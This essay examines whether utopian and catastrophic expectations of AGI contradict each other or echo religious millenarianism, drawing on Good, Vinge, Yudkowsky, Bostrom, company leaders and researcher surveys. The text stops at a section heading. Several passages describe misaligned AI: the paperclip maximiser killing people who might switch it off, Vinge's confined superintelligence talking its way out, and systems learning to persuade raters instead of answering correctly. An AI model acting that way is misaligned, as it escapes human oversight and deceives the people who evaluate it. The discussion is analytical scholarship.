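# Utopian and catastrophic expectations of AGI: whether they are consistent, and whether they are millenarian

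## What are the hopes and fears about AGI, and what is the charge of millenarianism?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. Many of those who build it or write about it expect it to change human life more than any earlier technology did. The changes they describe tend to be extreme, either a golden age without disease or want, or the death of everyone. Some people think either could happen. Critics reply that holding both expectations makes no sense, or that they repeat in technical language what religions have long taught about the end of the world. Millenarianism is historians' term for the belief that the present world will soon end and give way to a perfected one.

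### AGI, superintelligence and the Singularity

Unlike a chess program, which can only play chess, an AGI could also draft a lease, find the fault in a hospital's billing software and then learn a job that nobody had trained it for, much as a capable new employee would. Researchers disagree about how capable a system must be to count as AGI. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) require the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They divide human cognition into ten abilities, such as reasoning, working memory and visual processing, weight them equally, and count only a score of 100% as AGI. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and its GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%, and both got zero for storing new long-term memories. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects this definition and most of its rivals, arguing that human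 cognition is not really general and so is a poor standard. The dispute has little effect on the hopes and fears about AGI, most of which concern machines far more capable than any of these definitions require.

Such a machine would be a superintelligence, an AI far better than any human at nearly every intellectual task. While an AGI might do the work of a good chemist, a superintelligence might answer in an afternoon questions that the world's chemists had worked on for decades, and be just as far ahead in law, programming and persuasion.

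Some people expect the step from AGI to superintelligence to be short because of an argument the mathematician I. J. Good made in the 1960s. Designing machines is itself intellectual work, so a machine that did it better than people could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". If the first redesign took a year and each later one took half as long as the one before, an endless series of redesigns would fit into two years (1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2). No physical process could keep that up forever, but the example shows why people borrowed the word "singularity" from physics, where it means the point in a black hole where the known laws give out. In AI, the Singularity is a predicted point after which machines improve themselves so fast that human affairs change in ways no one can forecast. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological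 Singularity*, predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years.

Not everyone who expects very powerful AI expects a Singularity. Susannah Crockford, a scholar of religion, surveys the field in *Artificial Intelligence and Technological Millenarianism*, published in the academic *Critical Dictionary of Apocalyptic and Millenarian Movements* (CDAMM). She notes that the philosopher Nick Bostrom takes an intelligence explosion seriously but rejects predictions of a Singularity. She also cites the AI researcher François Chollet, who argued in 2017 that bottlenecks and diminishing returns would keep progress roughly linear. This disagreement matters because much of the writing that critics call religious depends on an intelligence explosion.

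### The hope

The hope is stated most fully in transhumanism, the movement that favours using technology to overcome human limits such as ageing, death and weak intellect. Most people would welcome a better treatment for heart disease, but a transhumanist would also like one that stopped people from growing old at all. Bostrom (2014), in *Introduction—The transhumanist FAQ*, formally defines transhumanism in two parts. One part affirms that such improvement is possible and desirable, and the other is the study of the technologies' "ramifications, promises, and potential dangers". His definition therefore makes attention to danger part of transhumanism.

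Some transhumanists hope to become posthuman. *The Transhumanist FAQ* uses the word for possible future beings whose basic capacities exceed those of present people so radically that they are no longer unambiguously human. EBSCO's *Posthuman* summarises a more exact definition that Bostrom gives elsewhere. On this definition, a posthuman has at least one capacity, in healthspan, cognition or emotion, well above the maximum that a human can reach without technology. Someone still healthy at 300 would qualify, even with an ordinary memory and ordinary moods.

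Most accounts of the golden age begin with an end to disease and ageing. Next comes abundance, because machines would do the work cheaply. People could enhance their own minds, or upload them, which means copying the pattern of a brain into a computer in the belief that the pattern is the person. Their descendants could settle space. Bostrom (2012), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, groups much of this under the term "technological maturity", a condition in which a civilisation has about as much productive power and control over nature as it could ever get. He suggests that a mature civilisation could send out self-replicating probes, rework human biology and run whole minds on computers. AGI would be the means, because if the obstacle to all of this is a shortage of scientific and engineering work, machines that do such work faster and better than people would remove it.

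According to *Transhumanist Values*, some transhumanists look after their health, or arrange to have their bodies frozen after death, to raise the chance that they personally will live to become posthuman. By Crockford's figures, about 250 people in the United States were in frozen storage by 2014, and another 1,500 had arranged to be.

### The fear

An early transhumanist *FAQ* lists lifelong happiness and an end to ageing and disease among the possible results of coming technology, then continues: "Or by contrast, it could mean that intelligent life will go extinct."

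The usual account of how AI might bring that about starts from misalignment, which occurs when an AI's goals differ from what its makers intended or what is good for people. A "goal" here is whatever the system's behaviour tends to bring about, and it need not involve any wish or feeling. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a small, harmless example. Researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent could still find its way around, but it ignored the coin and went to the old location. During training, going to that spot and fetching the coin had earned the same reward, so the researchers could not have told from the agent's success which of the two it had learned.

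Developers can also reward the wrong thing. The safety report describes another experiment, in which people gave feedback on AI systems' answers. The systems became better at convincing these people that the answers were correct, but did not give correct answers more often.

High capability does not guarantee good goals. Capability is skill at reaching a goal, and training can improve that skill while leaving the goal wrong, because developers can reward only what they manage to observe. More skill may even make the problem worse. The safety report cites early evidence that more capable systems are more likely to find behaviour that nobody wants but that the feedback rewards by mistake. A truly intelligent machine would probably understand what its makers meant, but it could do so without sharing their goals.

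In Bostrom's best-known thought experiment, an extreme case of the problem, someone gives a superintelligent machine the task of making as many paperclips as possible and sets no reasonable bounds on it. The machine turns every resource within reach, and eventually the universe, into paperclips. It kills people because they are made of usable material and might switch it off, not because it hates them.

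The safety report defines loss of control as one or more AI systems operating outside anyone's control, when regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. For that to happen, the systems would need the ability to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability, and an opportunity to do so, such as access to power grids or computing infrastructure. Misalignment is the most commonly discussed source of the tendency, though a person could also direct a system to undermine control. Experts disagree widely about how likely this is. Some find human extinction plausible, while others think that AI will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch the dangerous behaviour in time. The idea is also somewhat vague. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that writers on the subject often fail to explain what control is, and so what people would lose.

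An existential risk is a risk of extinction, which is the plainest case, or of the permanent loss of most of the future's potential value. A virus that killed everyone would qualify, as would a worldwide regime that left everyone alive but permanently blocked all further progress. A war that killed most of humanity would not qualify if the survivors could rebuild.

Bostrom measures such a loss by the size of the future that would be lost, so hoping for a larger future gives more reason to fear losing it. If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, it will hold 10¹⁸ years of human life, or 10¹⁶ lives of a century each. Lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point (10⁻⁸) would then be worth a hundred million lives in expectation. For a future in which minds run on computers across the reachable universe, his lower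 estimate is 10⁵⁴ years of experience. Bostrom openly assumes that a life counts the same whether or not it has begun. A reader who rejects this assumption can still think extinction very bad, since eight billion people would die.

His definition uses "humanity" to mean intelligent life that originated on Earth, whatever its species. On his view, it need not be a catastrophe if people changed themselves into something biologists would no longer classify as *Homo sapiens*, but permanently preventing such a change might be one.

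### Millenarianism, apocalypse and eschatology

"Millenarianism" comes from the Latin for a thousand. In the New Testament's Book of Revelation, Christ and the resurrected martyrs reign for a thousand years before the final judgement. Scholars now use the word more broadly. CenSAMM's *Millenarianism* (2021), an entry in the same dictionary as Crockford's, applies it to claims that the world's order will rise into a long period of harmony, either directly or after a collapse into discord. This salvation typically comes to a people or a chosen group, so one person's hope of heaven does not count. William Miller, a farmer in New York State, is a textbook case. He calculated from the Book of Daniel that Christ would return in 1843. When that did not happen, some of his followers recalculated and gathered to wait on October 22, 1844.

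Eschatology is a broader term than millenarianism. It means a doctrine about how history ends and what follows, or the study of such doctrines. Examples include the Christian teaching on the Last Judgement and the Buddhist teaching that the Buddha's message will fade from the world until the next Buddha comes.

"Apocalypse" causes the most confusion. The Greek *apokalypsis* means a revelation or unveiling, and it came to name a kind of ancient text in which a supernatural figure, usually an angel, discloses hidden things to a human being. Collins (2005) explains in *Apocalypse* that the Jewish texts about history, such as Daniel and 4 Ezra, emphasize the replacement of the present order by a radically new one. In 4 Ezra, the whole creation returns to its first silence, but only for seven days, and Revelation closes with a new heaven and a new earth. In the classic sense, then, an apocalypse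 includes both the destruction of the old world and the arrival of a new one. In everyday English, the word has come to mean only the destruction. CDAMM shows from the *Oxford English Dictionary* that by 1940 an American magazine could use "the threat of apocalypse across the Atlantic" to mean only a war. A journalist who calls a warning about AI apocalyptic probably means the word in this everyday sense, while a historian may mean it in the classic sense.

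Most scholars of millenarianism think a movement without a god can be millenarian. CenSAMM's entry cites long-running comparisons with communism, which expected revolution to remake society, and with Nazism, which proclaimed a thousand-year Reich. It also includes groups that await rescue by extraterrestrials. Crockford describes "technological millenarianism" as the belief that technology will bring either a new golden age or the destruction of the human race, and she says that this is a looser use of the word.

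Defining these terms loosely has drawbacks. Collins thinks that apocalypticism, strictly speaking, should imply a claim to supernatural revelation, and nobody makes that claim for the paperclip story. CenSAMM warns that liberal writers have used millenarian language to discredit rivals on the left and the right as fanatics. It is not always easy to tell whether a critic means "millenarian" as a description or an insult.

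### Two separate accusations

Ruby Thelot (2026) makes a recent and blunt version of the religious charge in *The AI Apocalypse*, an essay for the US-based Social Science Research Council. He compares expectations about AI with a pattern he finds in most millenarian stories, which runs from a corrupted world through prophecy and tribulation to utopia. In his comparison, aligned superintelligence takes the place of the kingdom of God, and misaligned superintelligence resembles the Antichrist. He concludes that warnings about AI matter less for policy than as an expression of repressed ancient anxieties.

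The charge of millenarianism is that these expectations are disguised religion. It concerns where the expectations come from and what they resemble, so a critic has to support it with history and comparison. Critics who make the separate charge of contradiction say that someone who expects AGI both to save humanity and to kill everyone cannot mean both. Whether they are right depends on what the person asserts, with what probability and on what conditions, and on whether the person's values and actions fit together, so the history of religion doesn't help to judge this second charge.

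People often accuse expectations of AGI of being both inconsistent and millenarian, but either charge could be true without the other. A religion can foretell both catastrophe and paradise without contradiction, as Revelation does, because paradise comes afterwards. A view can also be inconsistent without being religious, like that of an investor who is certain that a company will go bankrupt this year and also certain that it will double its dividend.

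The charges of contradiction and millenarianism can conflict. If believers in AGI follow the millenarian pattern, in which a time of suffering leads to a perfected world, then their hope and fear belong to one coherent story and the charge of contradiction fails. The transhumanist FAQ, however, joins its two prospects with "or". In the FAQ, humanity goes extinct if the golden age does not come, and nobody is left to enjoy a paradise afterwards.

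## Do the same people hold both expectations?

Several of the best-known writers on AGI have held both expectations, though not always at the same time or with the same confidence. Their own texts are more reliable evidence of their views than later summaries, which tend to sort people into optimists and pessimists.

### I. J. Good and Vernor Vinge

I. J. Good, the mathematician behind the idea of an intelligence explosion, worked with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre, and was one of the main users of Colossus, an early electronic computer. He was already describing such an explosion in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (Good, 1959). He wrote that it might lead "to a Utopia or to the extermination of the human race", depending on how the machines handled the problem, and that the important thing would be to give them the aim of serving human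 beings.

Good's later and more famous paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, though most writers date it to 1965), sounds more hopeful. It begins, "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." He meant what people now call a superintelligence, and he went on to call it the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The proviso is strange, since people would already need the machine's cooperation to learn how to control it. Gray (2023), in *The human era is ending*, quotes the passage but stops just before the proviso.

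By 1998 Good had become gloomier. Barrat's *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* describes a biographical note that Good submitted when he received an award for computer pioneers. Barrat got a copy years later from Good's former assistant. In the note, Good said he now suspected that "survival" in his opening sentence should be "extinction". He thought that international competition would keep people from stopping the machines, and he compared humanity to lemmings.

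Good had already named extermination as a possible result in 1959, so the change that Barrat and Gray both present as a reversal was smaller than it looks. He changed his view of which outcome was likelier, and the reason he gave had more to do with rivalry between countries than with the nature of the machines.

Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and science-fiction writer whose 1993 essay popularised the Singularity, thought Good had not followed his own idea to its most disturbing consequences. Vinge wrote that a machine like Good's would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. He considered physical extinction possible, and perhaps not even the most frightening possibility, given how people treat animals. He also did not expect confinement to work. He asked his readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do.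 For every minute the masters experienced, the prisoner would have almost two years, long enough to think up some "helpful advice" that would incidentally open the door.

In the same essay, Vinge wrote that if people's most extravagant hopes came true, humans would become their own successors and could live for as long as the universe allowed. Despite his "rampant technological optimism", he admitted that he would sometimes feel more comfortable if these events were a thousand years away rather than twenty. He thought that if a Singularity was possible, humanity couldn't prevent it, because every advance in automation gives someone an advantage. People could at most influence the conditions under which it began.

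The utopia and the extermination that Good described are different outcomes, but Vinge's best and worst cases are harder to separate. Vinge thought that minds able to merge, copy themselves and grow without limit would fulfil many old dreams, but would also undermine the idea of a separate self so thoroughly that, seen another way, the result looked much like his worst case.

### Eliezer Yudkowsky

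Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI who co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has changed his position more than any other writer discussed here. He described this change in a series of blog posts in 2008. People remember their younger selves unreliably, and Yudkowsky says in one post that he finds his old writings too painful to read. But several of his messages from the 1990s survive and support the main points of his account.

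Yudkowsky (2008), in *Raised in Technophilia*, recalls that as a child he saw scientists and engineers on one side and, on the other, the sort of people who had once opposed smallpox vaccination and steam engines. When someone said that technology had risks as well as benefits, he suspected a bid for applause or a hidden attempt to regulate it out of existence. He came across the idea of an intelligence explosion in 1996 and, according to *My Childhood Death Spiral*, knew at once that he would spend his life creating one. That November, in *Sites* (Yudkowsky, 1996), he announced a web page that offered readers an interim meaning of life: "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!"

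A year later he tried to prove that building a superintelligence had to be right. *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* reconstructs the argument. If life has no meaning, all outcomes are worth the same. Let *p* be the probability that life has a meaning. The expected gain from building a superintelligence is *p* times the gain if life has meaning, plus (1 − *p*) times zero, so only the first term can affect the decision. Since people have failed to work out life's meaning, they need a superintelligence to find it. On this argument, if the machine then wiped out humanity, that would only show that doing so was right.

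The arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't establish that the gain in the first term is positive. Yudkowsky relied for that on the unstated assumption that any mind that worked out what was right would necessarily do it, but a burglar can know that burglary is wrong and still commit it.

His first doubts came from a dispute about molecular nanotechnology, which would build things atom by atom. In 1997 or 1998 he heard fellow enthusiasts say that weapons made with it would be easy to defend against. He disagreed, and while arguing he noticed for the first time that intelligent life from Earth might not survive. He decided that AI had to arrive before nanotechnology did, which gave him a new reason to keep his old plan, and he became no more cautious about AI.

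In an exchange of messages in December 1998, Nick Bostrom objected to Yudkowsky that it was not at all certain a superintelligence would be moral, since some very intelligent people are wicked. He wanted designers to build in strong moral drives, including a high value on human survival, and to take as many precautions as they had time for. Yudkowsky (1998) called this "exactly the wrong answer". He argued that designers would get the values wrong and that a superintelligence might magnify their mistakes into an unimaginable hell. He preferred an AI that searched for the correct moral answers itself. He gave a 1% chance that built-in constraints could bring people to "paradise" where they would otherwise face extermination, and he compared the Singularity to a three-billion-ton truck that nobody could stop.

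So Yudkowsky could already picture extermination while he was still urging speed. His tone in those years was close to rapturous. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, he looked forward to the day when a programmer would finish the last line of code and see "the Final Dawn". *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) proposed an institution to help bring the Singularity about, and the Singularity Institute, which later became MIRI, was founded in July 2000.

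Yudkowsky dates the real break to late 2002. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he describes realising then that his AI proposals of 1997, so far as they were coherent, would have been fatal if carried out. He had accepted for some time that designers needed to make an AI friendly, but he had thought of failure as something that could happen in principle but not to him, much as a teenager without a seat belt thinks of a crash. He concluded that he had to stop and admit that he did not know how to build such a machine safely. The institute's purpose changed too. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, which he wrote with Salamon and colleagues, gives its aim as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion.

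In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also of MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that a superintelligence would kill every human being and that governments should stop anyone from building one. Sigal Samuel, who interviewed both men for *The AI doomers are not making an argument. They’re selling a worldview*, reports that Yudkowsky has put the odds of that outcome at 99.5%, while Soares told her "above 95 percent". *Book Review*, a largely favourable assessment of the book, explains that the claim applies to a superintelligence made with something close to current techniques and under something like present conditions, a qualification the book's title leaves out.

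That condition is compatible with the old hope, which Yudkowsky still holds. He told Samuel that humanity has "literally nothing else" to bet on if it is ever to colonise the galaxies, and that aligning a superintelligence is possible in principle. In a 2024 statement, MIRI said that never building smarter-than-human systems "would be tragic" and that it wanted humanity to build them once people knew how to do so safely. *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, by the philosopher Émile Torres in Truthdig, quotes this statement and an interview in which Yudkowsky speaks of "a glorious transhumanist future" and imagines "beings of light having lots of fun".

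Torres is a hostile critic who has picked the most startling remarks, but the remarks are consistent with what Yudkowsky told Samuel. Torres also accuses him and Soares of hiding these hopes from their readers. That may be true of the printed book, but the book's website is more open. There, in *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares address "our fellow technophiles" and warn that rushing to build superintelligence would ruin "all these hopeful dreams". Yudkowsky still has these hopes, but he no longer believes that building AI quickly would fulfil them. One route he now prefers is human augmentation, which he discusses in his interview with Faggella, *Human Augmentation as a Safer AGI Pathway*.

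### Nick Bostrom

Bostrom never reversed his view in this way. In the 1998 exchange he was already arguing for precautions, and one of his reasons was that he wanted superintelligences to "allow us to upload". He feared a badly made superintelligence partly because it might deprive people of the posthuman life he hoped for.

The two expectations also appear together in his academic work. *Existential Risks* (2002) lists a badly programmed superintelligence among the things that could wipe out humanity, and also counts losing the posthuman future as a disaster. *Superintelligence* (2014) is mostly about how such a machine could escape control, but in it he thinks that extremely good outcomes and outcomes as bad as extinction may both have a significant chance. *Deep Utopia* (2024) assumes that everything has gone well and asks what people would do with their lives once machines could do every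 job better.

Bostrom takes up different questions in his 2014 and 2024 books, so he might seem a pessimist to someone who had read only the first and a dreamer to someone who had read only the second.

### The people who run AI companies

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has written an essay on each expectation. *Machines of Loving Grace*, from October 2024, describes what might follow if powerful AI goes right. By "powerful AI" he means a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, running in so many copies that together they would amount to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He suggests that it could compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten. That might eliminate most cancer, reliably prevent nearly all natural infectious disease, and double the human lifespan. He also hopes for better mental health,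 rapid growth in poor countries and stronger democracies.

Amodei describes something less than a Singularity. He argues that experiments take time, data are often scarce and human institutions move slowly, so even a very intelligent system could not transform the world in days. But the longer lifespans he describes would satisfy part of Bostrom's definition of a posthuman.

*The Adolescence of Technology*, from January 2026, is about the dangers. It opens with a scene from the film *Contact*, in which an astronomer says she would ask an alien civilisation how it survived its technological adolescence without destroying itself. Amodei then describes five groups of risks. AI systems might act against human interests on their own, individuals might use them to make weapons capable of mass killing, governments or companies might use them to seize power, many people might lose their jobs, and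 very fast change might have harmful indirect effects. He believes humanity's odds are good if it acts carefully. The essay presents the world of *Machines of Loving Grace* as the adulthood that a civilisation reaches if it survives its adolescence, so he means the two pieces to belong together.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has sometimes expressed both views in a single conversation. In a January 2023 interview, he said that the best case was so good he found it hard to imagine, and that the worst was "lights out for all of us". That May, he and Amodei signed a one-sentence public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman's essays since then have been more optimistic. In *The Intelligence Age* (2024), he looks forward to repairing the climate, founding a space colony and discovering all of physics.

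A company head's public statements are weaker evidence of belief than the note Good wrote for a ceremony, which nobody read out there. Talk of miracles attracts investors, and talk of catastrophe can make a product sound powerful. But Altman wrote in February 2015, months before OpenAI was founded, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

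Employees who have less to sell also talk this way. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported in September 2026 on Anthropic staff who spend their evenings discussing how AI could cure cancer or "go rogue and destroy humankind". The head of the company's alignment research put the chance that AI would kill humanity within a decade at over 10%. Axios reported that the industry's builders call the future miraculous or apocalyptic, "sometimes in the same breath".

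### AI researchers in general

All of these people are prominent, and ordinary researchers might think differently. The best evidence about ordinary researchers comes from AI Impacts, a group that has surveyed AI researchers repeatedly since 2016. Its largest published survey, from autumn 2023, received answers from 2,778 people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals, about 15% of those invited.

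In one question, they had to suppose that machines would eventually be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and then divide 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity. These ranged from "extremely good" (for example, rapid growth in human flourishing) to "extremely bad" (for example, human extinction). The answers are well suited to studying overlap because each person had to assign a percentage to both extremes.

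Researchers commonly give weight to both extremes. About 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Of these optimists, 48% still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, which is roughly a third of all respondents (0.68 × 0.48 ≈ 0.33). Among the pessimists, who thought bad outcomes more likely, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one.

These figures support only a modest conclusion. Someone who gives extinction a 5% chance does not expect it as Yudkowsky does, and someone who hopes for "rapid growth in human flourishing" may be thinking of better medicine, not mind uploading. People who were worried or excited about AI may also have been more willing to fill in the questionnaire. And the answers date from 2023, when AI systems could do far less than they can now.

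### People who hold only one

Accelerationists, who argue for developing AI as fast as possible, have utopian hopes for AGI but little fear of catastrophe. *Positive visions for AI*, an essay critical of them, quotes their best-known figure as saying that "you cannot stop the acceleration" and might as well embrace it. It adds that although accelerationists use cosmic language, the futures they describe often seem to go no further than successful start-ups.

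Some transhumanists also feel more hope than fear. In January 2026 Yudkowsky debated three old acquaintances from the Extropians, a 1990s mailing list where transhumanists discussed future technology. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), whose writer places himself in the "hardline pro-AI camp", reports that the philosopher Max More stressed the danger of not using AGI. More argued that everyone now alive is dying of old age and that AGI could help prevent this. Others in the debate wanted several layers of imperfect safeguards, while Yudkowsky demanded near-perfect safety. These others did not deny that AI was dangerous, but thought people could manage the danger as it arose.

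Fear of AGI without the utopian hope has become common in politics. When an Anthropic researcher resigned in September 2026 and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives", US senator Chris Murphy spoke of a "blind race to build a death machine first". Senator Bernie Sanders had already proposed a ban on superintelligence. Neither senator said anything on that occasion to suggest that he wanted to become posthuman.

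Gray fears AI and openly scorns hopes for a posthuman future. He thinks AI poses a threat to humankind that nobody can remove, though he doubts it will cause extinction. He expects rival AI systems to fight and perhaps wreck one another, but he worries more that people will withdraw into simulated lives. The superhumans whom futurists imagine seem to him to be inflated versions of the futurists themselves, cleverer but no funnier than people today.

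Torres agrees with Yudkowsky that an uncontrolled superintelligence would probably kill everyone, though Torres does not believe that anyone is close to building one. But Yudkowsky wants a halt until people learn how to build a superintelligence safely, whereas Torres wants a permanent ban. Torres thinks that nobody could ever control a superintelligence, and also rejects the posthuman future it is supposed to bring.

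## Can someone believe both without contradiction?

Whether the two expectations contradict each other depends on the conditions attached to them. It is a contradiction to say unconditionally both that AGI will give everybody a wonderful future and that it will kill everybody, but people who hold both expectations rarely state them unconditionally. Good and Yudkowsky, for instance, both attached conditions to their hopes and fears.

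### Two branches

The usual reasoning starts from three premises. If people build AGI, it will be very powerful. Power makes good results better and bad results worse. Whether the results are good or bad depends on whether the AGI has the right goals and on who controls it.

Ordinary technology gives some support to the premise that the same power can do great good or great harm. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) points out that advances in biotechnology might let someone design a virus as contagious as influenza and as deadly as HIV. The same field could produce better vaccines and antiviral drugs, and both uses draw on the same knowledge, such as how viruses enter cells. Bostrom had earlier written in *Existential Risks* that machine intelligence and other radical technologies bring "unprecedented opportunities and risks".

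Given these premises, the hope is that life will become far better if people build AGI with the right goals and no tyrant gets hold of it. The fear is that the result will be a catastrophe if its goals are wrong or a tyrant does get hold of it. These beliefs don't conflict, because they apply under different conditions. A driver on a mountain road may likewise believe that the family will be home by six if the brakes work and that the car will go over the edge if they fail, and holding both beliefs is a good reason to check the brakes.

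One group of forecasters has written scenarios for both outcomes. In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published *AI 2027*, which, in Rodriguez and Cox's summary, ended in human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. The same team later published *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the United States and China agree to ban runaway intelligence explosions and check that each side complies, and superintelligence arrives only in 2040, after a decade of cautious alignment work. The team presents the later scenario as what ought to happen, so it does not retract the earlier one.

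Novelists and film-makers paired hopes for AI with fears of it long before these forecasters did. Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal's *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019) sorts the hopes and fears in 300 works of fiction and nonfiction into four pairs. People hope that AI will let them live much longer, but fear losing their identity. They hope for a life free of work, but fear becoming obsolete. They hope that AI will fulfil their desires, but fear that humans will then have no use for one another. They hope that it will give them power over others, but fear that it will turn against them. For Cave and Dihal, control determines whether the hope or the fear prevails in each pair.

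The survey is evidence of what people imagine, which Cave and Dihal warn may be quite detached from the real technology. It also shows that the division into two branches is a little too neat. A world in which machines did all the work would fulfil both the hope for ease and the fear of obsolescence. Expecting both is still consistent, since a retired man can enjoy his free mornings and miss being needed. The hope for power over others is different, because one person's success would be a catastrophe for everyone else. Getting the machine's goals right is therefore not enough if the wrong person chooses them.

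### An example with numbers

Putting probabilities on the beliefs is a stricter test of whether they are consistent. Imagine a forecaster who thinks there is an 80% chance that people will build AGI this century. If they do, she thinks there is a 50% chance that it will both have the right goals and be in decent hands. If both are true, she puts a very good outcome at 90% and something in between at 10%. If either is false, she puts catastrophe at 60% and something in between at 40%, since people might notice the trouble in time. These numbers are invented to show how the beliefs fit together.

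| What happens this century | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| No AGI | 1 − 0.8 | 20% |
| AGI and a very good outcome | 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 | 36% |
| AGI and a catastrophe | 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 | 24% |
| AGI and something in between | 0.8 × 0.5 × (0.1 + 0.4) | 20% |

The four probabilities add up to 100%, so her beliefs are coherent. She thinks a very good outcome is more likely than a catastrophe, but a 24% chance of catastrophe is still high enough to justify serious worry.

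She can also say that a very good outcome is 90% likely if things go right and that a catastrophe is 60% likely if they go wrong. These figures can consistently add up to 150% because they depend on different conditions. A critic who heard the percentages without the conditions might well think she had contradicted herself.

But she could not consistently say that a very good outcome and a catastrophe are each more likely than not. Only one of them can happen, so their probabilities cannot add up to more than 100%. If she believed both claims, she would gladly pay 51 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the outcome is very good, and another 51 cents for one that pays a dollar if there is a catastrophe. The two tickets would cost her $1.02 and could never pay more than a dollar in total.

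Her claims would still contradict each other if she attached a condition to only one of them. Suppose she said that a catastrophe from AGI is more likely than not, but that if people build AGI, a very good outcome is more likely than not. Such a catastrophe can happen only if people build AGI, so its probability given AGI must be at least as high as its probability overall, which she puts above 50%. That leaves less than 50% for a very good outcome if people build AGI.

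The same arithmetic works for a pessimist like Yudkowsky. Suppose he gives a 99% chance that a superintelligence made with present methods would kill everyone, and a 90% chance that one made after people had solved alignment would bring a very good outcome. Suppose also that he is sure people will eventually build one or the other. If he thinks there is a 10% chance that they will solve alignment first, he must put the very good outcome at 9% (0.1 × 0.9) and catastrophe at about 89% (0.9 × 0.99). If an effective treaty raised that 10% to 50%, his figures would become 45% and about 50%, even though he hadn't changed his mind about either kind of machine.

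A person can therefore have great hope "if alignment is solved" and still expect almost certain doom. The 90% measures how much people would gain by solving alignment and shouldn't be read as a forecast of whether they will.

### Why not something in between?

The three premises allow for a middling outcome. A forecaster who put 95% on such an outcome would be just as consistent as the one in the example, but she would have little to hope for or fear. Those who say that AGI will bring either the best or the worst must therefore also claim that middling outcomes are unlikely, which is the weakest step in the reasoning.

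Bostrom's *The Future of Humanity* contains the fullest argument for a view like this. He sorts long-run futures into four families: extinction, repeated collapse and recovery of civilisation, a levelling off of development at or somewhat above its present level, and a posthuman condition. "Posthuman" here describes a state of civilisation rather than a kind of being, so an enormous rise in population or life expectancy could be enough, even if nobody had altered human biology. Bostrom thinks repeated collapse and levelling off are unlikely to last.

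He finds it implausible that development has already reached its final level, because that would mean it had stopped during the most rapid change in recorded history. If the world economy kept growing at the pace of the half-century before he wrote, the world would be seven times richer by 2050 and almost fifty times richer by 2100.

Development might instead rise for a while and then stop, and Bostrom considers what could stop it permanently. The laws of physics do not seem to forbid a posthuman condition. Technical difficulty would have to block every route, including biotechnology, nanotechnology and AI, because a long route would only delay development. If people decided to stop, every country and underground group would have to comply for tens of thousands of years. A government that enforced the decision by controlling people's minds might change human life so much that the result counted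 as posthuman.

Endless cycles of collapse and recovery would need an even stranger cause, one strong enough to bring down every advanced civilisation, including those that expected it, but never strong enough to kill everyone.

The rest of the argument is that even a small chance, in each century, of humanity dying out or becoming posthuman makes one of the two almost certain in the end. If that chance is 1% per century, the probability that neither has happened after 100 centuries is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. After 1,000 centuries it is about 0.004%.

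However, Bostrom notes that humanity may never leave the middle if the chance of leaving shrinks fast enough. If that chance starts at 1% and halves every century, the chances add up to only about 2% (1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2), and humanity has roughly a 98% chance of staying in the middle forever. A very stable political system with great powers of surveillance might have this effect, so Bostrom thinks a plateau could last longer than a cycle of collapses. But if such a regime permanently blocked all further progress, his definition of existential risk would count it as a catastrophe. The middle seems to contain fewer outcomes partly because he classifies its most durable form as a disaster. Someone who thinks that ten billion people living ordinary, comfortable lives for a million years would be a decent result will count more outcomes as part of the middle.

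Two other objections seem to me stronger, in the sense that the argument has no answer to them on its own terms.

 

Bostrom's argument covers a very long time, while most hopes and fears about AGI concern the next few decades. If the chance of paradise or extinction were 1% per century, a hundred generations could still pass without seeing either. To expect either one this century, a believer must also assume something like an intelligence explosion. Bostrom himself explains that this might not happen, because if each improvement in intelligence is harder to find than the last, progress could slow even as the machines doing the research get better.

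The other is that he rules out a middle level of technology, not a middling quality of life. A civilisation of a trillion people could count as posthuman by its population alone and still have dull jobs, unhappy marriages and unfair courts. Bostrom warns in the same paper against calling technological development "progress", because greater capability need not make things better. His argument therefore gives some reason to expect either extinction or a radically different world, but no reason to expect that world to be wonderful. Whether a posthuman future would be good at all is a separate dispute.

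### The premise that hope and fear share

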